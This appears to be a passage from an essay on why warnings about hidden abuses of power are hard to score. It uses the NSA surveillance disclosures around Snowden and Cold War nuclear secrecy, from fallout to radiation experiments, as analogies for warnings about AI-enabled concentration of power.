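A tornado warning is for a specific place and time, so people there soon find out whether it was right. Few warnings about AI and power can be checked this way. A claim that AI will eventually let a small group control the state has no deadline, so it can never become a false alarm in the sense used here. A forecast with a date is easier to check but still hard to score. If someone gives extinction within a decade a 10 percent chance, they think it probably won't happen, so 10 years without extinction wouldn't show that they were wrong.

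A listener could judge that forecaster only over many forecasts. If the events someone calls 10 percent likely happen about a tenth of the time, listeners have reason to trust the numbers. The probabilities in the salting experiment came from real weather forecasts, and those in Bolton and Katok's game were correct by design. Nobody has a comparable record for AI-enabled coups. People can still infer from a stated probability that the speaker is unsure, but they have little way of knowing whether the number is accurate. Critics could build a record by also predicting smaller events by set dates, such as a particular agency signing a contract that allows it to analyse purchased location data.

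Political warnings can also prevent the events they warn about. A tornado warning can't stop the tornado, and salting a road doesn't change the temperature, so the road manager always learns whether the salt was needed. But if a legislature bans secret loyalties in military AI and no coup follows, the ban may have worked or there may never have been a danger. Opponents can call the warning a false alarm, the people who gave it can claim success, and the public can't tell who is right. Averted dangers could therefore make people less responsive to warnings, just as false alarms do, and the most effective critics would lose credibility.

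Claims about secret plots are even harder to score, because believers can explain away an inquiry that finds nothing and never count the claim as a false alarm. Someone who alleges an undated plot may never have to admit an error, which is an unfair advantage over a careful critic who names a date and a probability and can build up a visible record of errors. People who didn't believe the allegation may still grow tired of hearing it.

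Warnings about AI and power also come from many unrelated people. In the earlier worked example, a careful source lost credibility because listeners judged it by a record it shared with other sources. The studies here show that people may respond less to a source after it has been wrong, but none tested whether one person's false alarm makes people ignore someone else.

Manzey and colleagues' second experiment may be the most useful for documented concerns, because people can check those too. Students who could check an alarm no longer ignored it, even when it was wrong nine times out of ten. A legislator's staff could also check a warning about surveillance, if they have time. Overworked staff are more like the students with the extra task, some of whom ignored nearly every alarm even though they could have checked it. Nobody can check a secret contract, and reading an available one takes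 much longer than the eight seconds in the experiment.

Allan Mazur, an engineer and sociologist who compared true and false warnings about technology, cautions that acting on a false one wastes money, frightens people needlessly and damages the credibility regulators need for the next risk. But staying silent has drawbacks too. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, a conference paper on floods and bushfires, notes that officials may play down a threat or delay a warning because they worry the public will tire of the message. The evidence from tornadoes is mixed, so somebody with good evidence of an abuse of AI has little reason to withhold it just because other people have raised false alarms.

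## Surveillance before and after the Snowden disclosures

For more than a decade before 2013, people warned that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was collecting information about ordinary Americans in bulk. Some exaggerated and others were careful, but officials contradicted both. In 2013, Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agency's documents. Anyone can now compare the warnings with the facts and ask what changed people's minds.

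### From the Church Committee to the phone database

In 1975, decades before the Snowden disclosures, reporters and a Senate committee under Frank Church exposed two NSA programs that spied on Americans. *The Snowden Affair* (Richelson, 2013) recounts that under SHAMROCK, for thirty years, companies gave the agency the telegrams that crossed their networks, and that under MINARET the agency searched intercepted messages for names on a watch list, which included opponents of the Vietnam War such as the actress Jane Fonda. Church warned on television that a government that turned this technology on its own people would leave them nowhere to hide. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a secret court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence.

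In the 1990s people raised the alarm about ECHELON, partly by exaggerating it. ECHELON was software used at stations where the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand intercepted satellite traffic. It picked out messages, especially faxes, that contained chosen keywords and sent them to analysts. Richelson says that claims of a far more extensive global system caused an international controversy and led the European Parliament to investigate. In 2001 the Parliament's inquiry concluded that the system existed but could probably do much less than some of the press had assumed. The exaggeration thus helped bring about an inquiry that confirmed the sound part of the claim and corrected the rest. The Parliament voted on the findings six days before the September 11 attacks, after which few people were still interested.

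After those attacks, President George W. Bush let the NSA intercept some international calls and emails without a warrant. The *New York Times* revealed this in December 2005, having held the story for about a year at the government's request, and Bush confirmed it the next day. In May 2006 *USA Today* reported that the agency also had a huge database of Americans' phone calls, built with the help of three phone companies. Nobody in government confirmed this story, and the newspaper soon told readers it couldn't establish that two of the companies, BellSouth and Verizon, had contracts to supply the records. A 2007 study by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, found the public facts about any such program "limited and in some instances inconsistent", as quoted by Richelson. Snowden's leak proved the story's central claim in 2013.

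### Mark Klein and Room 641A

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group in San Francisco, began hearing rumors of mass surveillance soon after the September 11 attacks. Cohn recalls in *The Whistleblower Who Uncovered the NSA's 'Big Brother Machine'* that people in the telecommunications industry told her and her colleagues about it in confidence. None of them would speak on the record or provide documents, so the group couldn't bring a case.

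On January 20, 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, brought the company's wiring plans to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. The executive director was friendly but a little wary when he rang the bell in a trench coat and asked whether "you folks" cared about privacy. Other visitors had sincerely believed that the government or aliens had put a chip or a magnet in their brains, and the staff usually had to turn them away.

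At a building on Folsom Street, Klein had maintained the equipment that connected AT&T's network to the rest of the internet. The traffic travelled as light through glass fibers. On the sixth floor, the fibers ran into a cabinet of splitters, which divide a beam of light in two so that each half carries the whole signal. One half went on to its destination, and the other went into Room 641A next door, which only workers with NSA clearance could enter. No internet user would notice, because splitting the light doesn't interrupt or slow the traffic.

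The EFF's staff could check Klein's claims, so he wasn't overlooked amid careless accusations, as a source like him easily could have been. They spent a few hours with him and then asked telecommunications experts, who agreed that the arrangement would work. One called it a "country tap". The rumors had also made the EFF's lawyers more willing to believe him than an outsider would have been.

Cohn calls Klein's evidence unequivocal, which is a little strong. Klein had no clearance and hadn't worked in the room, so his papers showed that a copy of the traffic went in but not what the NSA did with it. With the same wiring, the NSA could have kept everything, or searched the traffic for a few foreign suspects and discarded the rest. AT&T's lawyers later acknowledged in court that the documents were genuine without agreeing that they showed what Klein believed, according to the Los Angeles Times'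 *Edward Snowden’s not the first to make claims about NSA*.

When the EFF used the papers in a lawsuit against AT&T, a Justice Department lawyer warned Cohn that they might be classified, though they weren't marked as such, and that only the government could tell. If they were classified, he said, it was illegal for her to have them. A judge let the case go ahead, but in 2008 Congress protected companies that had helped the NSA from such suits, and the courts dismissed the case.

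### Why nobody could sue

The 2008 law also added Section 702 to the surveillance act. It let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. Americans who called or wrote to those foreigners could have their messages collected too. On the day the 2008 law was enacted, a group of lawyers, journalists and human-rights organisations sued to overturn it, because their work required them to talk to people the government was likely to be watching.

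To sue in an American federal court, a plaintiff has to show an actual injury or one that is "certainly impending". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), decided that February, five of the nine justices ruled that the plaintiffs hadn't done so. They thought it "highly speculative" that the government would soon intercept these people's conversations, because that depended on five things happening:

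- The government would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
- It would have to use Section 702 to do it, rather than some other power.
- The secret court would have to approve.
- The interception would have to succeed.
- The plaintiffs' own conversations would have to be among those it caught.

Even if each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of happening, all five would happen only 33 percent of the time, assuming the steps were independent. But the plaintiffs had many contacts and conversations, so the chance that the government would intercept at least one conversation was much higher. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought common sense was enough to show that such an interception was likely.

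The majority also pointed out that the plaintiffs didn't actually know whom the government targeted. They couldn't have known, because the government kept its targets secret. The plaintiffs argued that if they couldn't sue, nobody could. The Court replied that this was no reason to let them, and said the law could still be challenged in other ways. For example, criminal defendants could contest evidence once prosecutors told them it came from this surveillance. At the time, prosecutors had never told a defendant this. They first did in October 2013, after the leaks had drawn attention to the omission.

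These plaintiffs challenged a published statute through lawyers. They alleged no plot and said only that interception was likely. The Court never ruled that they were wrong about the surveillance, but a newspaper reader could easily have taken "highly speculative" to mean that it had.

### Binney and the dossiers

William Binney's warnings were less cautious. He had worked at the NSA for more than thirty years and helped design ThinThread, a system for sorting internet data. The Intercept's *CIA Director Met Advocate of Disputed DNC Hack Theory* (2017) describes how he fell out with the agency when it chose a more expensive system from an outside contractor. He complained to a congressional aide, retired in the autumn of 2001 and later joined a complaint to the Defense Department's inspector general. After the *New York Times* story, the FBI raided his home because officials wrongly suspected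 he was one of its sources, but they never charged him.

VentureBeat reported that by 2012 Binney was telling audiences the NSA had taken programs he built and begun "spying on everybody in the country". He said its software built a profile of everyone whose data it took in. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, officials denied such claims by Binney and other former employees, and dismissed them as conspiracy theorists who had lost a bureaucratic fight. Binney had lost one, which gave listeners a reason to wonder about his motives but was not evidence about the NSA's databases. Experiments on the label "conspiracy theorist" suggest that it may have made little difference by itself, but these officials could also claim to have seen the secret files.

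The denials were sometimes false. In July 2012, the NSA's director, General Keith Alexander, responded to reports about a new data center in Utah by saying, "We don't store data on U.S. citizens", according to The Washington Times (2012). He called the idea baloney. At the time, the agency was storing records of most Americans' phone calls.

Later that month Alexander gave a more defensible answer, because the question was easier. Somebody at a hacker conference asked whether the NSA really kept a file on everyone and, if so, "can I see mine?" Alexander said absolutely not, and called the story of "millions or hundreds of millions of dossiers" false. If a dossier means a file somebody has compiled about a particular person, he may well have been right. But a listener would have concluded that the agency had nothing on most Americans. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee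 and knew about the phone records, wrote to ask for clearer public answers. Alexander replied that complete answers would reveal classified information.

Wyden tried again at a public hearing in March 2013. He told James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, that he didn't know what "dossier" meant in this context, and asked whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir", and when Wyden pressed him, "Not wittingly" (PolitiFact, *James Clapper's testimony one year later*).

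Clapper (2013) apologised in a letter that June and called his answer "clearly erroneous". He explained that the word "dossiers" had made him think of the content of communications, not phone records. His staff had privately admitted the error to Wyden's staff soon after the hearing, but he couldn't correct it in public until the government declassified the program. Even on Clapper's own account, secrecy let a false denial stand for three months while his staff and Wyden's knew it was false.

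This exchange is the best evidence that exaggeration can protect the people it accuses. An official accused of keeping files on everyone can truthfully deny it, and the denial also seems to refute the smaller, true claim. But the question about files was also useful, because Alexander's answer led Wyden to ask Clapper a question without the exaggeration, and Clapper answered it falsely on the record. Snowden later called Clapper's testimony his breaking point. He had contacted a journalist the previous December, so the testimony can't have been what first prompted him to act, but it may have made him more determined.

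### What the documents confirmed

On June 5, 2013, *The Guardian* began publishing stories based on Snowden's documents. One of the first documents was a four-page order from the secret court requiring a Verizon subsidiary to hand over records of all its customers' calls, including calls within the United States. The records contained the two phone numbers and the time and length of each call. The order showed that *USA Today* had been right about the database, but it doesn't prove that the newspaper had also been right about Verizon in 2006.

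Other documents described PRISM, which used Section 702 to obtain foreign targets' emails and chats from companies such as Google and Facebook. The government then released more documents itself, including a secret court's 2011 opinion that found part of the NSA's internet collection "deficient on statutory and constitutional grounds". An internal report leaked to the *Washington Post* listed 2,776 breaches of the rules over a year. Richelson notes that the report attributed most of them to foreign targets who had entered the United States while under surveillance. Alexander had called the idea of storing Americans' data ludicrous. Fourteen months later, in September, he told senators that the NSA sought the phone records of all Americans and that there was "no upper limit", according to Common Dreams' *NSA Chief* (2013).

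Binney was right that the agency collected data about almost the whole country, and he had said so when its director was denying it. The documents did not confirm his claim that it profiled everyone, nor did they show that officials listened to everybody's calls. President Barack Obama said within days that nobody was listening to people's calls. That was true of the phone-records program, but he was again denying something worse than what the documents described. Whether collecting the data amounts to "spying on everybody" depends on what counts as spying. Clapper compared the database to a library where officials needed a warrant to take down a book, and argued that a record nobody opened did no harm. Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, answered that a list of calls can show who rang a suicide hotline or a divorce lawyer.

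The leaks also led to a new exaggeration. A slide about PRISM said that the NSA collected data directly from internet companies' servers. Early reports took this to mean that the agency could take whatever it wanted, which the companies denied. An oversight board later explained that the government sent the companies particular email addresses or other identifiers, and the companies had to hand over the matching messages. So people misunderstood even a genuine document when they read one line of it without knowing how the program worked.

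The security expert Bruce Schneier was among the few outsiders who read the files early. In *Snowden Ten Years Later*, Schneier (2023) writes that people in his field had long assumed the NSA conducted this kind of surveillance, but that having the details confirmed "made a big difference". They had believed the general claim without ever working out what it involved.

### Courts and Congress after the leaks

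Seven weeks after the first story, the House of Representatives voted on a proposal to stop paying for the bulk collection of phone records. It failed 217 to 205, a narrow margin that surprised both sides.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, then examined the program with access to classified information. In January 2014, three of its five members concluded that Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law the government relied on, didn't authorize the program. The board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. That July, it judged the core of the Section 702 program lawful and valuable, though it had doubts about some ways the government collected and searched Americans' messages. Before the leaks, critics and defenders had mostly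 argued about "NSA surveillance" as a single program. Once the facts were public, people could oppose the phone database and still support the surveillance of foreign suspects.

In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York also ruled that Section 215 didn't authorise the phone program, but left open whether the program violated the Constitution. The ACLU had brought the case, and this time the government couldn't have it dismissed as speculation, because the ACLU was a Verizon customer and the order to Verizon was public. The plaintiffs in the two cases had much the same fears and were about equally careful, and differed mainly in whether they had a document as evidence.

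The USA Freedom Act, passed in June 2015, ended the government's bulk collection of phone records. The records stayed with the phone companies, and the NSA had to request those connected to a particular number or other specific term. The agency ended this smaller program in 2019. Schneier wrote in 2023 that the government's powers "haven't been restricted in any way", which overlooks the act. His claim that surveillance as a whole became no less aggressive is better supported.

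### What the public thought

Public opinion changed less than the law did. In the days after the first stories, 47 percent of Americans disapproved of the government's collection of phone and internet data to fight terrorism. By the following January, 53 percent did, according to the Pew Research Center's *How Americans have viewed government surveillance and privacy since Snowden leaks* (2018). Forty-nine percent said the leak served the public interest and 44 percent said it harmed it, while 54 percent wanted the government to prosecute the leaker.

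Comparisons with earlier years are rougher because pollsters asked about different programs. In January 2006, after the *New York Times* story, 51 percent of respondents found it acceptable for the NSA to investigate terrorism suspects by listening to calls and reading emails without a court's approval. In June 2013, 56 percent accepted the NSA's tracking of millions of people's phone records under secret court orders. Overall support was similar in the two polls, but it shifted greatly by party. Acceptance fell from 75 percent under Bush to 52 percent under Obama among Republicans, and rose from 37 to 64 percent among Democrats. Many people seem to have judged the surveillance by who was in charge of it, which would limit the effect of any warning, wild or careful.

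None of these questions was about whether people believed the surveillance was happening, so the answers can't show how much the documents changed belief. A person could have believed Binney all along and approved of what he described. After the leaks, 70 percent believed the government used the data for purposes other than fighting terrorism, and 27 percent thought it had listened to their own calls or read their emails. The documents hadn't shown that this was true of most of those 27 percent. The disclosures may have encouraged that belief, but nobody can tell without a figure from before June 2013.

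### Section 702 in late 2026

The dispute over Section 702 continues. Congress let it expire on June 12, 2026, for the first time since 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance continues because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. The current order lasts until March 17, 2027. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target.

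Supporters want to restore the law before the newly elected Congress takes office. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they include the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees, while Wyden and others want major reforms first. In mid-November it was undecided whether the renewal would go into the annual defense bill. More than 25 civil-society groups, including the EFF, oppose adding it there without a proper debate.

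The main argument now is over whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected messages for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites FBI figures showing that such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The groups also want to stop agencies from buying personal data from brokers, the practice that worried Amodei. Both sides can now cite published statistics and court opinions, which neither Binney nor Alexander's audience could do in 2012.

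Officials can exaggerate too, and some now take care not to. When the law lapsed, Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told Michigan Public (2026) that he didn't want to "overhype" the danger. He said the lapse was clearly not a horrific risk, but it was irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid.

### Binney and the 2016 hack

American intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia hacked the Democratic National Committee and stole its emails during the 2016 election. In 2017 Binney became a leading advocate of a different explanation, that somebody inside the committee had copied the data onto a storage device. He and other former intelligence officials published a memo arguing this from timestamps in files released by "Guccifer 2.0", an online persona that claimed responsibility for the hack. The timestamps seemed to show the files being copied faster than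 anyone could have sent them over the internet.

Thomas Drake, another NSA whistleblower and a long-time ally of Binney's, and several other members of the group publicly opposed the memo. They pointed out that such speeds were possible over the internet, and that the evidence came from Guccifer 2.0, whom the intelligence agencies believed to be a front for Russian intelligence. They wanted the group at least to withdraw its "assertion of certainty". The Nation's *A Leak or a Hack?* includes an outside technical review that describes several ways a hacker could have taken the files. The reviewer didn't rule out a leak, but he told everyone involved to separate what the data showed from educated guesses.

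The case against the theory grew stronger in July 2018, when the special counsel Robert Mueller charged twelve Russian military intelligence officers over the hack. Defense One (2018) also reported that the journalist Duncan Campbell, whose reporting had helped expose ECHELON, had concluded that Russian intelligence altered data in the files to make the theft look like an inside job. If Campbell is right, Binney fell for the kind of planted information that Keeley warned about.

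Binney's record was a poor guide here because he was relying on a different kind of evidence. He knew about the NSA's programs because he had worked on them, but he told Mike Pompeo, then director of the CIA, that his claims about the hack relied only on online analyses of what Guccifer 2.0 had published. In the terms of the worked example, the same person can have a high likelihood ratio on one subject and a low one on another. Yet his reputation helped the theory spread. Pompeo invited him to CIA headquarters in October 2017, at President Trump's urging, a better official reception than he ever got for his warnings about the NSA. His mistake doesn't make those warnings less accurate, since the documents that confirm them don't depend on him.

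### Whether exaggeration or secrecy delayed belief

One could blame the exaggerators for the long delay before 2013. They gave officials a story about dossiers to deny, and they made it natural to group a man like Klein with the visitors who said they had chips in their heads. On this view, Congress and the public would have listened sooner if all the critics had claimed only what they could prove.

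Critics who kept to what they could prove also failed. The plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty* made modest claims and lost. Wyden had seen the classified facts, and in 2011 he warned the Senate that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. He couldn't say what the interpretation was, and Congress renewed the powers that week.

That doesn't settle the question, because discrediting by association would also make careful critics fail. It is more helpful to look at what they lacked. The Supreme Court's majority explained its reasons at length, and the decisive one was that the plaintiffs didn't know whom the government targeted, not that other critics had made wild claims. The EFF couldn't sue until Klein arrived because its earlier sources were afraid to go on the record. *USA Today* couldn't stand fully behind a story whose main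 point was true. In each case people couldn't get the evidence they needed because it was secret, and official denials took its place. When the documents came out, the exaggerations continued, but the courts and Congress acted anyway.

So secrecy and denial were probably the main reasons people took so long to believe the surveillance was happening, and exaggeration made the denials easier. But disbelief wasn't the only obstacle to limiting it. Bush confirmed the warrantless wiretapping in 2005, and Congress responded in 2008 by making much of it legal.

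A single case can't show how large each effect was, because nobody can rerun the years before 2013 without Binney or the people who talked about dossiers. The documents also arrived together with an official admission, months of front-page coverage and Snowden's flight to Moscow, so they may not account for everything that followed. And people study this case because the secret came out. If another agency has kept a similar program hidden, the people who warned about it still look like cranks, and nobody counts them among the critics who failed because of secrecy. People have also forgotten most of the warnings about surveillance that were wrong.

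A leaked contract could show, for instance, that an agency was using AI to combine purchased location records. That could settle some worries about AI, just as the Verizon order settled the argument over the phone database, but warnings about a future coup would still rest on reasoning.

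## Nuclear secrecy, its real cover-ups and its planted myths

The NSA's critics had to wait for documents because surveillance leaves almost nothing for an outsider to examine. Open-air nuclear tests left radioactive dust on pastures and fishing boats, so critics of the American weapons program could sometimes measure what officials denied. Some still waited decades for the papers that explained it.

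### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the wartime bomb project to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and created a legal category called Restricted Data. The category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons" (quoted in Physics World), as well as data on producing nuclear fuel and using it for power. According to D’Agostino (2021), the reasoning was that the bomb was a unique threat and needed its own legal category.

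An ordinary government document becomes secret when an official classifies it, but under a reading of the law known as "born secret", Restricted Data could be secret from the moment anyone thought of it, inside or outside the government. Alex Wellerstein's *Restricted Data* (2021) is the main history of this system. Rindzevičiūtė (2023), in *Roundtable 15-11*, explains that Wellerstein treats secrecy as a "regime", meaning the ideas, routines and organisations needed to keep it going.

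The AEC also had a conflict of interest. It tested the bombs, monitored the fallout and told people living nearby whether they were safe. Outside scientists couldn't check its safety claims without knowing how powerful an explosion had been and what the debris contained, but the AEC usually kept both secret. Scientists who did know held security clearances, which the AEC could revoke, as it did with J. Robert Oppenheimer's in 1954.

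Determined outsiders could still work out a good deal. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, written by Howard Morland, who had no clearance. It eventually dropped the case. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that the government leaked the secret itself by trying to suppress Morland's drawings.

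### Castle Bravo

On March 1, 1954, the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons and got 15. Radioactive coral dust fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, which was outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. All 23 crew members developed radiation sickness.

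Ten days later the AEC announced that a routine test had unexpectedly exposed 28 Americans and 236 islanders to some radiation, that nobody had burns and that everyone was well. Some of the islanders had already vomited, and within days many had burns and were losing their hair. At the end of the month the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told reporters that the boat must have been inside the danger zone and suggested that chemicals in the coral, not radiation, had damaged the crew's skin. Privately, he told President Eisenhower's press secretary that the boat was probably a "Red spy outfit". He had no good evidence for that, so one of the clearest cases of conspiratorial alarm in the fallout dispute came from the official in charge of the tests.

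Japanese scientists undid much of this by analysing the dust and publishing their results. The physicist Joseph Rotblat used those results to work out that most of the bomb's energy had come from splitting uranium, which was why it produced so much fallout. In February 1955, almost a year after the test, the AEC acknowledged that fallout had dangerously contaminated about 7,000 square miles. By then the boat's radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, had died. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American officials blamed hepatitis from blood transfusions. Both may have been right, since he needed the transfusions because of the radiation.

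American scientific societies asked for an outside study, and the Rockefeller Foundation paid the National Academy of Sciences to do one. About 100 scientists took part, including some government employees and advisers. They reported in 1956 that any radiation reaching the reproductive organs could do genetic harm, but that Americans were getting far more of it from medical X-rays than from fallout. Their findings were more worrying than what the AEC had been telling people, though less so than the claims of many AEC critics.

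### The Utah sheep

In the spring of 1953, ranchers were moving their sheep from winter pastures in Nevada to Cedar City, Utah, while the AEC tested nuclear bombs upwind in Nevada. About 4,400 of the roughly 11,700 sheep died, most of them newborn lambs. Veterinarians who examined the animals for the government at first thought that radiation had contributed to the deaths, but in January 1954 the AEC announced that it had not.

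The ranchers sued, and in *Bulloch v. United States* (1956) the federal judge A. Sherman Christensen ruled that they hadn't shown radiation to be the cause. More than twenty years later, a congressional inquiry and newly released files revealed more about how the government had handled the veterinarians' opinions, and the ranchers asked Christensen to reopen the case. In 1982 he found that the government had committed fraud on the court, because its staff had misled him, withheld information and pressed witnesses to change their opinions.

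An appeals court overturned that ruling in 1983, and the full court upheld the reversal in 1985. Fraud on the court is a narrow charge, roughly that somebody corrupted the judicial process itself, and the appeal judges thought the ranchers hadn't proved it. They didn't decide what killed the sheep. Harold Knapp, a former AEC scientist, had by then calculated that the sheep could have received a fatal dose from the grass they ate, a source the AEC's original estimates had largely left out. The courts therefore didn't establish that there was a cover-up in Utah, but they didn't clear the AEC of one either.

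### Pauling's petition and the baby teeth

The chemist Linus Pauling organised the best-known protest against nuclear testing. In January 1958 he and his wife, Ava Helen Pauling, gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. In 1960 the Senate's Internal Security Subcommittee summoned him twice. He handed over the signatures, which were already public, but refused to name the people who had collected them because he thought they might suffer for it. He risked prison for contempt, but the senators let the matter drop. They were much more interested in whether communists were behind the petition than in whether fallout was dangerous.

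The Greater St. Louis Citizens' Committee for Nuclear Information, founded by scientists and local residents, took a different approach. In late 1958 it began asking families for their children's baby teeth. Strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout, behaves chemically like calcium. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, and children who drink the milk build some of it into their bones and teeth. Baby teeth form before birth and during infancy and fall out about seven years later, so each one is a dated record of what the child took in. Children who sent in a tooth got a button to wear. By 1970 the Baby Tooth Survey had collected around 300,000 teeth.

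Louise Reiss, the doctor who ran the survey, published its first results in *Science* in 1961. They showed that strontium-90 levels rose with the tests. In later batches, children born in 1963 had about 50 times as much of it in their teeth as children born in 1950. Reiss's group did not allege a plot, and generally took care to point out that the figures measured how much the children had absorbed and couldn't show that it had made anybody ill. An opponent would have had to collect teeth to dispute the figures, but could still dispute what they meant for children's health.

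The AEC had been measuring the same substance in people since the early 1950s, partly in the bones of stillborn babies, and its staff used a cover story to get the bones. In its *ACHRE Report* (1995), the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found plenty of evidence that officials kept this work secret for public relations reasons, but had trouble finding a national security reason. Government-funded scientists began publishing bone measurements in 1957, so the survey wasn't the public's only source. Its advantage was that families in St. Louis knew where the data came from.

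The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere in August 1963, and Pauling's Nobel Peace Prize was announced on the day it took effect. Nobody can say how much the baby-tooth survey or the petitions contributed, because the Cuban missile crisis the year before had given the American and Soviet governments other reasons to negotiate.

### Where the critics overstated the danger

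Pauling assumed that the risk from radiation shrinks in proportion to the dose but never disappears, and he multiplied a tiny risk by the world's population over many generations. If fallout gives each person a 1 in 100,000 chance of a fatal cancer, an official can call the risk negligible, while a critic can say that fallout will kill 30,000 of the world's three billion people. (The risk here is invented, but the population is roughly right for 1960.) Because both statements are true, much of the public quarrel was about which one to print.

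Pauling's totals for deaths and birth defects were in the hundreds of thousands, and he stated them with more confidence than the biology allowed. Regulators still use his assumption that harm is proportional to dose to set safety limits, but nobody has been able to confirm it at such low doses. Studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors haven't found the increase in inherited disorders that he and many geneticists feared. This doesn't prove him wrong, because an increase in risk as small as the one he predicted for each child would be very hard to detect.

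Ernest Sternglass, a physicist in Pittsburgh, went much further. In 1969 he claimed that fallout had killed around 400,000 American infants, citing a slowdown in the decline of infant mortality. Arthur Tamplin, a scientist at the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, checked the argument, rejected it, and estimated at most about 4,000 deaths. According to his colleague John Gofman, AEC officials were glad to have the rebuttal but wanted Tamplin to leave out his own estimate. If Gofman's account is right, Sternglass's wild figure was useful to the AEC, as talk of dossiers later was to the NSA.

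The critics also focused most of the public argument on strontium-90, although iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, probably did more harm to Americans. Estimates made after a 1997 National Cancer Institute study put the number of extra thyroid cancers from the Nevada tests between 11,000 and 212,000, most of them curable. In the 1950s the AEC warned photographic companies before tests because fallout was fogging their film, but it did not warn families whose children drank milk contaminated by the fallout.

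### The radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb project injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium to find out how the body gets rid of it. In November 1993 Eileen Welsome, a reporter at the *Albuquerque Tribune*, published the names of several of them, and the story caused an uproar. But much of it wasn't new. McCally and Cassel (1994) point out in *U.S. Government-Sponsored Radiation Research on Humans 1945-1975* that a 1986 congressional staff report had documented most of the known experiments. These included giving radioactive iron to about 800 pregnant women in Tennessee and exposing nearly 200 cancer patients to high doses of whole-body radiation. Researchers had also published many of the experiments in medical journals.

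So the facts were available for seven years, and hardly anyone noticed. We don't need exaggeration or official denial to explain the lack of attention. Welsome showed that the code numbers stood for people with families. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, whose department had inherited the AEC's files, decided to open them. In January 1994 President Clinton appointed a committee of 14 private citizens and ordered every agency to give it whatever it asked for, even if it was secret.

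The Advisory Committee found that the plutonium reports had stayed secret because officials feared lawsuits and bad publicity. In February 1947 an AEC official reviewed one for release and warned that it could expose the government to "a devastating lawsuit". On April 17 Colonel O. G. Haywood instructed the AEC's office at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". In the full text, which the blog post *U.S. AEC document* (2012) reproduces, he told staff to classify such papers as secret. He exempted medical uses of radioactive materials that benefited patients, and he didn't mention national security. The committee allowed that some officials may have thought bad publicity was itself a threat to security. Still, the AEC was publicly saying at the time that it kept secrets only for the nation's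 safety.

AEC insurance and publicity staff were still vetting medical papers in 1949, and one of them worried that a paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees. In 1947 the AEC's general manager had required doctors to obtain patients' consent and to expect some benefit to the patients. The AEC would declassify only earlier experiments that had met this standard, so experiments that had violated it stayed secret.

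Some of the deception had no obvious purpose. The AEC denied sponsoring experiments on humans while its own isotope division was advertising their success, which is hard to explain as part of a well-run plot.

The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* reports nearly 4,000 federally sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most were not plutonium injections but tracer studies, in which doctors follow a small amount of a radioactive substance through the body, and they probably hurt nobody. In experiments that gave radioactive iodine to children, the committee identified about 500 people whose risk was more than minimal, and it expected 1.3 extra cases of thyroid cancer among them. But it also found patients who had died soon after large doses, and for most experiments only fragments of the records survived.

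The critics also underestimated how often the government had deliberately released radiation into the environment. In 1993 the public knew of 13 such releases, but the committee counted several hundred. Where scientists could reconstruct the doses, they thought direct harm to the public was unlikely.

The worst harm was to uranium miners, who had received much less attention. At least several hundred died of lung cancer from the radon gas in underground mines. The government was studying the miners and knew the radon levels were hazardous, but it neither required ventilation nor properly warned them.

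The committee judged that the radiation had probably done less damage than the secrecy and the later failures to be honest, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). Nobody can measure distrust and cancer on the same scale, but that judgment is plausible for the tracer studies and not for the miners.

### Compensation

Congress passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990 for uranium miners, people present at the tests and "downwinders", who had lived where fallout landed. The act lapsed in 2024, and Congress revived it on July 4, 2025, as part of a tax and spending bill. The bill passed the Senate 51 to 50 (Kimball, 2025, *Republican Spending Bill Revives Program for Radiation Victims*).

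The new version covers many more people, taking in all of New Mexico, the site of the first atomic test in 1945, all of Utah and Idaho, and people who lived near bomb-project waste in parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska. Most successful claimants receive $100,000, but those who lived near the waste generally get $50,000, and their survivors get $25,000. By November 17, 2026, according to the Justice Department (2026), people had filed more than 67,000 claims under the revived law, and the department had approved over 14,000 and awarded more than $1 billion.

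These payments don't show that fallout caused any particular illness. Under the Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* guidance, claimants need to prove only that they were in a listed place for long enough and later developed a listed disease. Congress chose that rule because hardly anyone could prove causation, partly because they lacked records that the government should have kept.

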